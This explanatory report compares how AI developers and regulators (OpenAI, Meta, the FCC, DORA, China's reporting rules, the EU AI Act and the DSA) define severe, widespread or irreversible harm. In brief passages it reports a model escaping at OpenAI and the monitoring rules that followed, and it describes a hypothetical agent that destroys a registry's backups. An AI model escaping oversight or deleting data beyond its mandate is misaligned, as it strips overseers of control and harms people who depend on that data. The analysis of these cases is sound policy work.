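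OpenAI's practices have changed more than the framework's text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. If staff cannot rule out a critical security violation within 30 minutes of an alert, the company expects them to pause the activity.

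OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI says smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. The rule on halting development allows this only if those controls were already the safeguards it calls for. OpenAI has not announced any change to the five conditions.

### Meta's version of the condition

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, partly informed its conditions. Meta's four conditions are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added "measurable" and put figures on the size of the harm. Meta gave no figures, but its definition of a catastrophic outcome mentions potentially irreversible impacts, so permanence appears in two of its four conditions.

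Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams. Such fraud builds up over weeks or months, and a bank can sometimes return the money. Meta could answer that most victims never get their money back, which makes the harm irremediable in practice. OpenAI has no equivalent category for fraud, so two companies can use the same words about permanence and still track different risks.

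Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI says it may consult when it assesses risks. Membership does not require a developer to use permanence as a criterion. Anthropic is also a member, and the definition it recommended to Congress does not include permanence.

### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the main argument for treating permanent harm differently in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered choices such as whether to log an ancient redwood forest. If people do not yet know how much they will value the forest, they can preserve it and decide later with better information, but they cannot undo logging it. The chance to decide later has value, so even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count its loss against logging. In *Irreversible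 and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation, arguing that it can be worth paying to keep options open while knowledge improves.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to deploy a model. Deployment yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that the model is harmful and causes a loss of 40 in the second period instead. After the first period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful, even if the developer has not deployed it.

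| Choice | Model is safe (70%) | Model is harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, and can undo it | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 17 |
| Deploy now, and cannot undo it | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 5 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 7 |

The developer should deploy now if it can undo the deployment, because deploying now is then worth 17 and waiting is worth 7, but it should wait if it can't, because deploying now is then worth only 5. The benefits, the possible loss and the probabilities are the same in both cases, so permanence alone reverses the choice. A developer that couldn't undo the deployment, and compared deploying now only with never deploying, would wrongly deploy now because 5 is more than 0.

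Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12 (a 30% chance of losing 40). If the possible loss were 30, the expected loss would be 9, and deploying at once would be better even though nobody could undo it. So permanence matters much more when the possible loss is large or likely. This supports OpenAI's decision to require severity as well as permanence.

The example also explains why "instantaneous" and "irremediable" belong together. Withdrawing a model helps only if the developer learns of the danger before the loss occurs. An instantaneous harm leaves no time to withdraw the model, and withdrawing it cannot reverse an irremediable harm. In both cases the developer has to learn of the danger before release, and the tests for a Tracked Category are a way to do that.

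However, Arrow and Fisher's argument is about irreversible decisions, whereas OpenAI's condition is about irreversible harms. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it can't recall a virus that someone has already made with the model's help. Conversely, once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take the model back, even if every harm it causes is easy to repair. A policy on releasing weights therefore needs to consider both kinds of irreversibility.

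### Problems with permanence as a measure

Waiting is valuable only if the developer learns something by waiting. Suppose the truth about the model comes out only through use. A developer that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first, and deploying then would have an expected value of −5. It would do better not to deploy at all, so waiting would be worth 0. Deploying immediately would be the better choice, with an expected value of 5.

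A limited release could be better still. If the developer releases the model to a tenth of its users and the benefits and losses shrink in proportion, it gains 1 in the first period. Expanding later if the model is safe adds an expected 7, and the risk of a permanent loss of only 4 subtracts 1.2, for a total of 6.8. But the losses may not shrink in proportion, because a single user with a pathogen could start a pandemic. A small release gives much less protection against that kind of risk, so tests before release matter more.

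Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would help doctors treat a disease, some patients will die while its developer waits. If those deaths count as a loss of 3 in the worked example, waiting is worth 4 and deploying, at 5, is again the better choice. Sunstein made a similar point about climate policy, where warming may be irreversible but so is spending on cutting emissions. Regulators could not choose between the two using only a rule to avoid irreversible harm.

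Sunstein also noted that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody gets the time back. Someone whose wages arrive three days late, as in Incident A, never gets back those three days of worry. A permanence criterion therefore has to specify what must be restorable. For late wages, that is most obviously the money and any resulting fees. Releasing someone who was wrongfully imprisoned restores their freedom but not the months they spent in jail.

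OpenAI's wording avoids part of this problem because it refers to feasible measures to remediate a harm, which need not restore the past exactly. But OpenAI does not specify whether compensation is such a measure. If a cyberattack destroys a factory's machines, the owner cannot get them back but can buy new ones with enough money. Courts similarly consider whether money can make up for a harm when they decide whether it is irreparable. If compensation counts, most economic damage is remediable in principle, although hardly any company could pay hundreds of billions of dollars. If it does not count, the loss of a machine is irremediable in the same sense as a death.

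Compensation also shifts the loss to the developer without removing it. If the developer in the worked example has to pay its victims 40, the victims may be no worse off, but the developer is 40 poorer and the expected value of deploying is still 5. Paying victims makes the outcome fairer and gives the developer a reason to be careful, but it does not remove the reason to wait.

### Gradual harms that could be undone

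Harm meets OpenAI's fifth condition if it is either immediate or irremediable, so the condition excludes only harm that is both gradual and remediable. Such harm can be very large. Suppose a model that many retailers use to set prices raises the average bill of 100 million households by $20 a week. The households would pay an extra $104 billion a year, so their losses would pass $200 billion in less than two years and meet OpenAI's figure for "severe". The harm would be remediable, because the retailers could switch the model off at any time and a court could order refunds. The risk is plausible, testers could look for it in simulated markets, and it might well be new on that scale, in which case only the fifth condition would keep it off the list.

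There is a reasonable case for leaving such harms out. People have time to notice them and respond, so a company with limited testing staff should concentrate on dangers that cannot be remedied afterwards. Unlike a pandemic, high prices are something competition authorities and courts can deal with after the fact.

That case depends on somebody noticing the harm, but in Incident C the applicants may not notice it, and each employer sees only its own small share of the errors. Some gradual harms also become harder to undo as they grow. A firm that replaced its bookkeepers last month can probably rehire them, but after five years many will have retired or changed careers. If OpenAI judged such a harm at the start, it would look remediable, and by the time it became irremediable, it would be too late for early testing.

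Whether a harm counts as impossible to remedy can also depend on how OpenAI describes the outcome. Suppose a model runs thousands of fake accounts that slowly change how people vote. If OpenAI describes the outcome as a change in opinion, the harm is gradual and other people might correct it. If it describes the outcome as a stolen election, the harm begins when the wrong candidate takes office, and some of that candidate's decisions could be impossible to reverse. The second description is much more likely to satisfy the condition, because the condition applies "once realized".

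A better test would measure how much harm would build up before someone could realistically detect and remedy it. The pathogen could cause millions of deaths in that time. The pricing model might cause $200 billion of harm if investigators took two years, or $2 billion if they took a week. Detection time is difficult to forecast, and a company might be too optimistic. But OpenAI already has to forecast it roughly when deciding whether a remedy is feasible, and the estimates would improve as companies gained experience of monitoring.

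### Whether company definitions become law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which could let the state enforce a company's own definition. OpenAI's five conditions have mostly not become enforceable this way, because the company uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the law. That document uses the law's figures and single-incident rule, and has no permanence condition. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

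The legal document also put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks, although the subject had failed the company's own conditions. The document was written to meet legal requirements and doubles as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The company has set tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, so there is no threshold at which manipulation risk would stop a release.

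California's Attorney General could argue that the five conditions bind OpenAI anyway. In the legal document, OpenAI describes the two frameworks as together setting out its practices, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. OpenAI has the better argument, because it also warns there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework but did not, since SB 53 also penalises false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

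A developer that put a permanence condition in its SB 53 framework would have to follow it or risk a penalty. It could use the condition to cover more harms than the statute does, but not fewer. If a model's cyberattack did $2 billion of property damage in one incident, the harm would meet California's threshold even if engineers later repaired everything. The developer could also rewrite its framework. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days of making them.

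## Telecom, finance and cybersecurity rules that count people affected

A phone company whose network has just failed needs a test it can apply within hours, whereas OpenAI can take months to decide whether a harm would be permanent. Regulators of phone networks, banks and computer networks therefore often use a test based on how many people are affected.

### Phone outages measured in user-minutes

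Under *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), a rule of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a phone company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user-minutes. User-minutes are the outage's length in minutes multiplied by the number of users it potentially affects. An outage affecting 30,000 users meets both tests after 30 minutes, while one affecting 1,000 users becomes reportable only after 15 hours.

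The 30-minute minimum excludes every shorter outage, however many people it affects. If 2 million users lost service for 29 minutes, the company wouldn't have to report it, even though the total of 58 million user-minutes is more than 64 times the threshold. The current rule, the FCC's *Outage reporting requirements*, applies the minimum even to outages that affect emergency calls. It also doesn't add up repeated failures, so a network could go down for 20 minutes every hour without reaching the minimum.

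Staff at the Kansas Corporation Commission, a state utility regulator, wanted to lower the threshold to 150,000 user-minutes to capture more rural outages. A carrier would then have had to report an outage in the town of 1,000 after two and a half hours. The FCC refused, although it agreed that phones are especially vital in places far from emergency services.

The FCC's earlier outage rule had a threshold of 30,000 customers for 30 minutes. The FCC replaced "customers" with "users" because "customers" was more ambiguous. A company with 5,000 phones, for example, might count as one customer. The FCC also rejected a proposal to count blocked calls, which would have missed many of the people an outage could affect. An outage at 3 a.m. would block few calls, even though everyone who lost service might need to make one.

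The number of users is often an estimate. When a switch fails, a mobile company multiplies the number of large cell sites it has lost by its average number of users per site. If it has 10 million users and 20,000 sites, each site counts as 500 users, wherever it is. For ordinary phone lines, companies count phone numbers (FCC, *Definitions of metrics used to determine the general outage-reporting threshold criteria*, 2021), so someone with two numbers counts twice and a family that shares one counts once.

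Counting rules can also become outdated. The user-minute test for mobile networks covers only calls, paging and data services of the second generation or older, so a failure of modern mobile internet alone would not meet this test, even if it cut off millions of people.

One part of the rule handles missing data well. For some long-distance switching facilities, companies do count blocked calls, and they can use past traffic if live figures are unavailable. If a company can't obtain the figures by any permitted method, it must report the outage anyway, so it can't avoid reporting by keeping poor records.

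Most phone companies must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, send a fuller report within 72 hours and file a final one within 30 days. The FCC keeps the reports confidential, shares them with the Department of Homeland Security and uses them to advise the industry on preventing failures. An industry group had proposed voluntary reporting instead. The department would accept that only with persuasive evidence that every carrier would take part and report fully, and the FCC found none.

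Breaking the FCC's rules can lead to a fine, but a large outage doesn't in itself. In 2021 T-Mobile agreed to pay $19.5 million to settle an investigation into a 12-hour outage that had stopped thousands of emergency calls. The investigation concerned the company's duties to deliver those calls and warn emergency call centers, not the number of user-minutes.

Several companies may report the same failure, because each must report outages on facilities that it owns, leases or uses. If someone cuts a cable that four companies share, adding up their reports would count the cut four times. Companies may also have to file two sets of reports during a disaster, when the FCC runs a separate reporting system. In September 2025 the FCC (2025) clarified when disaster reporting suspends the ordinary duty to report outages.

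### Financial incidents that meet several thresholds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies. They must report "major" incidents involving their computer systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets a threshold for each of six criteria:

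| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them; there are alternative tests for counterparts, transactions and especially important clients |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
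| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for systems that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two Member States |
| Data loss | An impact on data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of these thresholds. A successful, malicious break-in that may lead to data loss is major without meeting a second threshold, even if no client notices it.

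Meeting the client threshold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an incident to be major. If a bank's app fails for all 5 million of its clients for 90 minutes, in one country and at a cost of €20,000, the outage meets only the client threshold. It becomes major once a newspaper covers it or several clients complain, which would probably happen before the app was restored. At a firm with 200 clients, an incident is major if it stops 21 of them from using a critical service for three hours. The 10% test makes the rule meaningful for small firms, while the 100,000 figure prevents a very large bank from ignoring a problem that affects only 2% of its clients.

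Who counts as a client depends partly on contracts. If Incident A happened at a payment firm that served 3,000 employers, the firm would have 3,000 clients. The 4 million people paid late would count only if the contracts explicitly covered them as beneficiaries. The incident would almost certainly be major either way, because downtime under DORA lasts until the firm has fully provided the delayed service, which takes three days here, and the fault would probably affect more than 10% of the employers or transactions.

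DORA also handles repeated failures better than the FCC's rule or California's single-incident rule. If incidents with the same apparent root cause occur at least twice within six months and together meet the test for a major incident, all but the smallest firms must treat them as one major incident. These firms check for such incidents every month.

A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The firm can leave the number of clients affected for a second report, due within the next 72 hours, and may estimate it from a comparable period. A final report on causes and costs is due within a month. The reports alert national authorities to problems that could spread. Each Member State sets its own penalties for failing to report.

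The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) contains the first year's results. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents, excluding the roughly 15% of notified cases that still lacked a final report. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. Firms most often classified an incident as major because of long downtime or because it met the test for clients, counterparts and transactions. A third of incidents had effects in another country.

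The authorities suggest that the low client numbers reflect quick detection and good containment. The design of the test could explain them equally well, because 10% of a small firm's clients may be only a few dozen people, and a break-in can count as major without affecting any clients. Nobody can separate these explanations using only incidents that firms classified as major.

The total is also a poor measure of how many separate failures occurred. On 27 February 2025, a storage fault disabled T2, which settles large payments between European banks, for about ten hours. It delayed salaries and pensions in some communities, much like Incident A. Each firm on which the fault had a major impact had to report it separately, and the number of reports rose visibly that month. Reports also rose after the power cut in Spain and Portugal that April. Three banks could each count the same customer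 as affected by one blackout.

Some of the reporting was poor. One firm misapplied the criteria for much of the year, which inflated the figures for its sector. The authorities suspect that banks under-report payment-related incidents, possibly because they select only one incident type when several apply. Firms left the cost field blank in about 15% of reports, and some entered a date where the form asked for the amount of money recovered. Problems with the client figures also reduced the amount of usable data. The authorities plan automated checks, which should catch a date in a money field but not a wrong yet plausible estimate of how many clients were affected.

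### China's grades for cybersecurity incidents

China's national reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in China, and they apply to software defects and natural disasters as well as attacks. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) includes an English translation of the grading guide. An operator must report an incident in any of the top three grades:

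| Grade | Share of a region's population affected | Number of people affected | Citizens whose personal information leaks | Views of illegal content after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 50% of a province | 10 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| Major | 50% of a municipal-level region | Probably 1 million | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Relatively large | 30% of a municipal-level region | 100,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |

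The translation gives 10 million people for both the first and second grades. This looks like a mistake, since the other counts in the table mostly change by a factor of ten from grade to grade. The error could affect how quickly a company's report reaches the national authorities, but not whether the company has to report.

Unlike under DORA, meeting any one condition is generally enough. The conditions also include economic losses, leaks of important data and interruptions to critical infrastructure, and each grade ends with a catch-all clause for other comparable threats. The rules count people whose daily life the incident disrupts through the loss of water, electricity, transport, medical care, shopping and similar services. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, lists the number of people affected among the conditions most relevant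 to ordinary companies.

Here too, a region's population determines whether the percentage or the fixed number is reached first. Tibet has about 3.6 million people, so an incident there can reach the top grade by disrupting life for 1.8 million, half its population. In Guangdong, which has well over 100 million people, the 10 million threshold applies first. A 2023 draft reported by Global Times set the provincial share at 30%, which would have put the threshold for Tibet at about 1.1 million. At the lowest reportable grade, the percentage rarely matters, because 30% of a region's population is below 100,000 only if the region has fewer than about 333,000 people, and most municipal-level regions have millions.

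Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, central government bodies within two and other operators within four. Another translation, China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, gives the same deadlines and says that an operator may add the causes and likely developments later. But the first report must describe the incident's impact, and the official form asks for the number of people affected. A company may therefore have to estimate that number within four hours, while a European bank can leave it until its second report.

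Fines for the most serious breaches of network-security duties can reach 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for a responsible individual, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO. Late or false reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties. An operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may have its penalty reduced or waived, which gives operators a reason to report incidents that reflect badly on them.

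JETRO expects Japanese companies in China to have few reportable incidents because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information. But compliance is not straightforward, because the guides differ on some figures. A complete interruption of critical infrastructure becomes reportable after 10 minutes in Morgan Lewis' translation but after 30 minutes in JETRO's table. The measures also don't specify how badly an incident must disrupt someone's work or daily life for that person to count as affected.

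### Which people to count in an AI incident

China's measures already cover some AI failures, because many AI services run on networks. If a faulty update to a medical chatbot disrupted care for 100,000 people, its operator would probably have to report the disruption. Proposals written specifically for AI have given such counts less weight. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out seven dimensions for designing a reporting system, including who reports, what type of incident they report and whether the law requires them to, but the number of people affected is not one of them.

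A legislature that wanted to count the people affected by AI could start with users, because developers have account records. This would work well for a chatbot that gives its users dangerous medical advice, but badly for Incident C, where the users are recruiters and the people harmed are job applicants. If 20,000 recruiters used the hiring model, a count of users would miss all 2 million applicants the model wrongly screened out. A developer that sells its model to other companies may not even know the number of users, since it might see only one corporate account for a product with a million users.

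Counting people subject to decisions fits Incident C much better. Employers have the application records, but none can tell whether an applicant was also rejected elsewhere. If each of the 2 million people was rejected by five employers, the records would contain 10 million rejections. Matching names across employers would give a count of people, but it would require collecting a large amount of personal data to investigate a harm that may itself involve personal data. A simpler rule would count decisions and set a higher threshold for them than for people, much as DORA has separate tests for clients and transactions.

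Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count everyone the faulty model assessed or only those it assessed wrongly. An employer can find the first number in its records within a day, but finding the second might require experts to review thousands of applications. The FCC's phrase "potentially affected" suggests using the first number. That number overstates the harm, which is acceptable for reporting but would be unfair as a basis for damages.

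AI can harm people who neither use a system nor receive a decision from it, such as viewers of a fabricated video about an election. For these harms, the law could count people exposed to the output, much as China counts views of illegal content on hacked websites. The platform that shows the video has the viewing figures, but the developer of the model that made it usually does not. Views are also a weak measure of harm, because 10,000 views could include those of automated accounts, repeat viewers and people who recognised the video as fake.

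A law would have to count different people for each kind of harm: users for bad advice, people assessed for decisions, and viewers for published content. It would also need thresholds that suit the size of AI services. A threshold of 100,000 people is high for most banks, but it is only 0.02% of the users of a chatbot with 500 million. If reaching that threshold were enough to trigger a report, the developer might have to report trivial faults every week. Requiring a second criterion, as DORA does, would eliminate many of these reports.

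Multiplying people by time, as the FCC does, would be less useful. In Incident A, 4 million people wait three days for their money, or 12 million person-days. If another system wrongly stopped disability benefits for 1,000 people for a year, the total would be 365,000 person-days. By this measure, the late payments are almost 33 times worse, though many people would think the opposite, because someone without income for a year can lose their home. User-minutes work for phone outages because an hour without a phone is a fairly similar loss for most people, and the FCC treats some emergency services separately.

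The data would have to come from several sources, since developers, employers, platforms and the people affected each know different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* recommends considering several reporting channels for this reason. It cites a study that estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff in the air traffic organization supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. Job applicants could similarly supply reports or add information to them in Incident C, but only if employers told them that a model had assessed them.

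More channels would also mean more duplicates. DORA partly solves this by allowing a supplier whose fault affects many financial firms to file one combined report for all of them under certain conditions. China requires operators to make their technical suppliers report incidents to them promptly. An AI law could combine the two approaches. The developer of the hiring model would tell every employer which version was faulty, each employer would send back the number of applicants that version had assessed, and the developer would file one report with the total. Someone who had applied to several employers would still be counted once for each, but the regulator would know that a single fault was involved.

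## EU systemic-risk rules: reach and irreversibility weighed together

EU rules for banks set the number of affected clients that counts towards classifying an incident as major. Some other EU laws set no such number and instead treat how widely a harm spreads and how permanent it is as factors to weigh. Under those laws, a regulator that wants to overrule a company has to show that the company judged these factors badly.

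Under the AI Act, factors such as reach and irreversibility help determine which risks the developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess, and which new uses of AI the European Commission may add to the high-risk list. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to make similar judgments, and the Commission has fined companies for making them badly.

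### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
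- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

This definition includes breadth twice, as "reach" and as "at scale", but does not include permanence. The Act separately defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so some harm must be possible. Without that requirement, the second feature could cover a model that a million firms use without trouble, because its reach gives it a significant impact on the market.

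The phrase "society as a whole" can cover harm that no particular person could complain about. Suppose AI agents send ministries so many fabricated comments that governments stop holding public consultations. The public would lose a way to influence the law, even though it would be hard to name anyone who had lost a right. The Act does not define the phrase, but Recital 110, part of its non-binding introduction, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes or economic security. These disruptions need not be irreversible, although only an irreversible disruption counts as a serious incident.

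The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities could exclude more than the other two requirements. Employers used simple software to screen applicants long before frontier models existed, so the developer of the hiring model in Incident C could argue that wrongful rejection is not specific to its model's capabilities. The same argument could apply to the payment fault in Incident A. The registry deletion in Incident B is more likely to meet the requirement, at least if the agent found and destroyed the backups using skills that only the most advanced models have.

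A separate test determines which developers must look for the risks in this definition. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

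### The presumption at 10,000 business users

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, by applying the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Five of the seven criteria describe the model itself, including its size, training data and benchmark results. The other two measure breadth. They are the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no threshold, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes this impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

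This presumption settles only one criterion. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria, so a basic translation model with 12,000 business users would not automatically qualify as a systemic risk. The developer could also try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that 9,000 of those businesses had registered but never used the model.

The number of registered business users is easy to take from a developer's records but gives only a rough idea of reach. A bank with 50,000 employees and a self-employed florist each count as one user. A chatbot with 80 million individual users but few business accounts does not trigger the presumption of high impact. The count also works badly for models with downloadable weights, because a firm can get a copy from another website without registering with the developer.

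### The deeming rule in Article 7

Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses of AI to the Act's high-risk list. A new use must fall within an area the list already covers, such as employment or essential services. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To compare the risks, the Commission must consider 11 criteria, which Article 7 does not rank or weight.

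One criterion is the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and its "ability to affect multiple persons" or to affect a particular group disproportionately. Another is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical solutions available. Under this second criterion, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

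A deeming rule makes the law treat something as true whether or not it is. A company can try to disprove the presumption about 10,000 business users, but the deeming rule in Article 7 applies even if the company shows that a particular harm was easy to reverse.

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills. It wrongly disconnects some, and the company restores their power within a day of a complaint. If the Commission wanted to add this use to the list, the company would argue that its mistakes are easy to reverse. Without the deeming rule, the Commission would need to find out how many households complained, how long the others went without power, and whether anyone who fell ill in a cold home had fully recovered, and the company would hold much of that evidence. Under the rule, the Commission only has to show that wrongful disconnection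 can harm people's health, because the law then treats the harm as not easily reversible.

Under the rule, the Commission therefore does not have to prove what happened after the harm or argue about what counts as putting things right. It must still show that the system could cause the harm and that the risk is as great as those already on the list. It must also weigh the system's benefits, which here might include lower bills for other customers.

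The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and the rule deems harms to those same three things hard to reverse. The reversibility criterion will therefore give the same result in nearly every case the Commission considers, so it can't help distinguish a wrong that a clerk corrects in an hour from one that lasts a lifetime. A legislature that wanted permanence to make a difference could instead presume that such harms are hard to reverse and let companies rebut the presumption with evidence that their remedies work.

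Article 7 also excludes compensation as a remedy, a point OpenAI's framework leaves open. The Commission must consider whether existing EU law gives people effective redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". This means a right to sue for money does not count in a system's favour the way a right to have a decision reconsidered does.

The deeming rule is acceptable partly because it leads only to a change in a list, not to an award of damages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also keeps a political check, since either institution can block an addition by objecting within three months, and they can extend that period by another three. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 7, but it delayed the high-risk rules, including this article, to December 2027. The Commission's power to make additions initially runs for five years from August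 2024, so two-thirds of that period will have passed before the criteria apply. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### Reach, speed and reversal in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for applying the definition of systemic risk. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work on its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

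The Code treats the three features in Article 3(65) as essential. It then lists six "contributing characteristics" that inform the developer's judgment:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- The risk grows with the model's reach.
- The harm can happen fast, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
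- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code thus makes permanence a factor, although the Act's definition omits it. The Code's wording is also more practical than "irreversible" alone, because it covers lasting changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" as well as those that nobody can undo. A ruined substation would clearly qualify.

The Code assigns no weights to reach and irreversibility. Suppose a developer finds that its model might give slightly wrong tax advice to 40 million people, who could file corrected returns. The model might also help stalkers find 2,000 people in hiding, who could not easily disappear again. The first risk affects more people, but the second is harder to reverse. If both risks have the three essential features, the developer could reasonably treat either or both as systemic.

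For four risks, the Code removes this discretion. Signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

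Whether any other risk counts as systemic depends on the developer's analysis. A developer that has signed the Code must first list possible risks. The Code's examples include risks to critical infrastructure, privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentration of power. The developer then decides whether each risk is systemic. If it is, the developer must write scenarios for it, estimate it, and decide whether it is acceptable.

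The harms that the casualty-and-dollar threshold misses are mostly in this second group. A signatory that never considered discrimination would have failed to follow the Code. But if it concluded, in a careful two-page analysis, that its model posed no systemic risk of discrimination, the AI Office would find it much harder to challenge, because it would have to argue that the analysis was wrong.

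### How the Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess four kinds of systemic risk at least once a year: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections or public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's well-being. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks.

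The DSA treats the breadth and permanence of harm as optional considerations. Article 34 requires platforms to consider the severity and probability of each risk. Recital 79, which isn't binding, gives examples of what they "could assess": whether the harm can affect many people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. A platform that ignored breadth and permanence would not automatically break the law, but it would have trouble explaining how it had judged severity.

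Since December 2023 the Commission has opened at least 13 proceedings that include these duties, counting four pornography sites separately. Far fewer have reached a final decision. On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, Alibaba's shopping platform, making it the third platform to receive a DSA fine (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The first fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Only the other two fines were based on the duties to assess and mitigate risk.

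| Case | Proceedings opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, no risk assessment before launch | April 2024 | TikTok withdrew its rewards programme; binding commitments, August 2024 | 105 days |
| Temu, poor risk assessment | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | About a year and a half |
| AliExpress, poor assessment and mitigation | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
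| Temu, poor mitigation | October 2024 | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Over two years, not yet final |

The quickest case concerned a TikTok programme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched it without first assessing the risk of addiction. This was also the simplest case to judge, because anyone can check whether a risk assessment exists. TikTok withdrew the programme, so the Commission never had to prove a breach.

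To fine the two marketplaces, the Commission had to show that what they had done was inadequate. In its preliminary findings on Temu in July 2025, it said the company had relied on general industry information instead of evidence about its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases suggested that shoppers looking for baby toys or small electronics were very likely to find products that broke EU rules.

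The evidence against AliExpress was more detailed. According to Stan, the company judged its moderation by a single metric that made the results look better than they were. In AliExpress's own tests, unsafe toys, dangerous cosmetics and counterfeit clothing stayed on sale for weeks after someone had flagged them. In the Commission's tests, the recommendation and advertising systems promoted illegal products. AliExpress also did not enforce its penalty policy for bad sellers.

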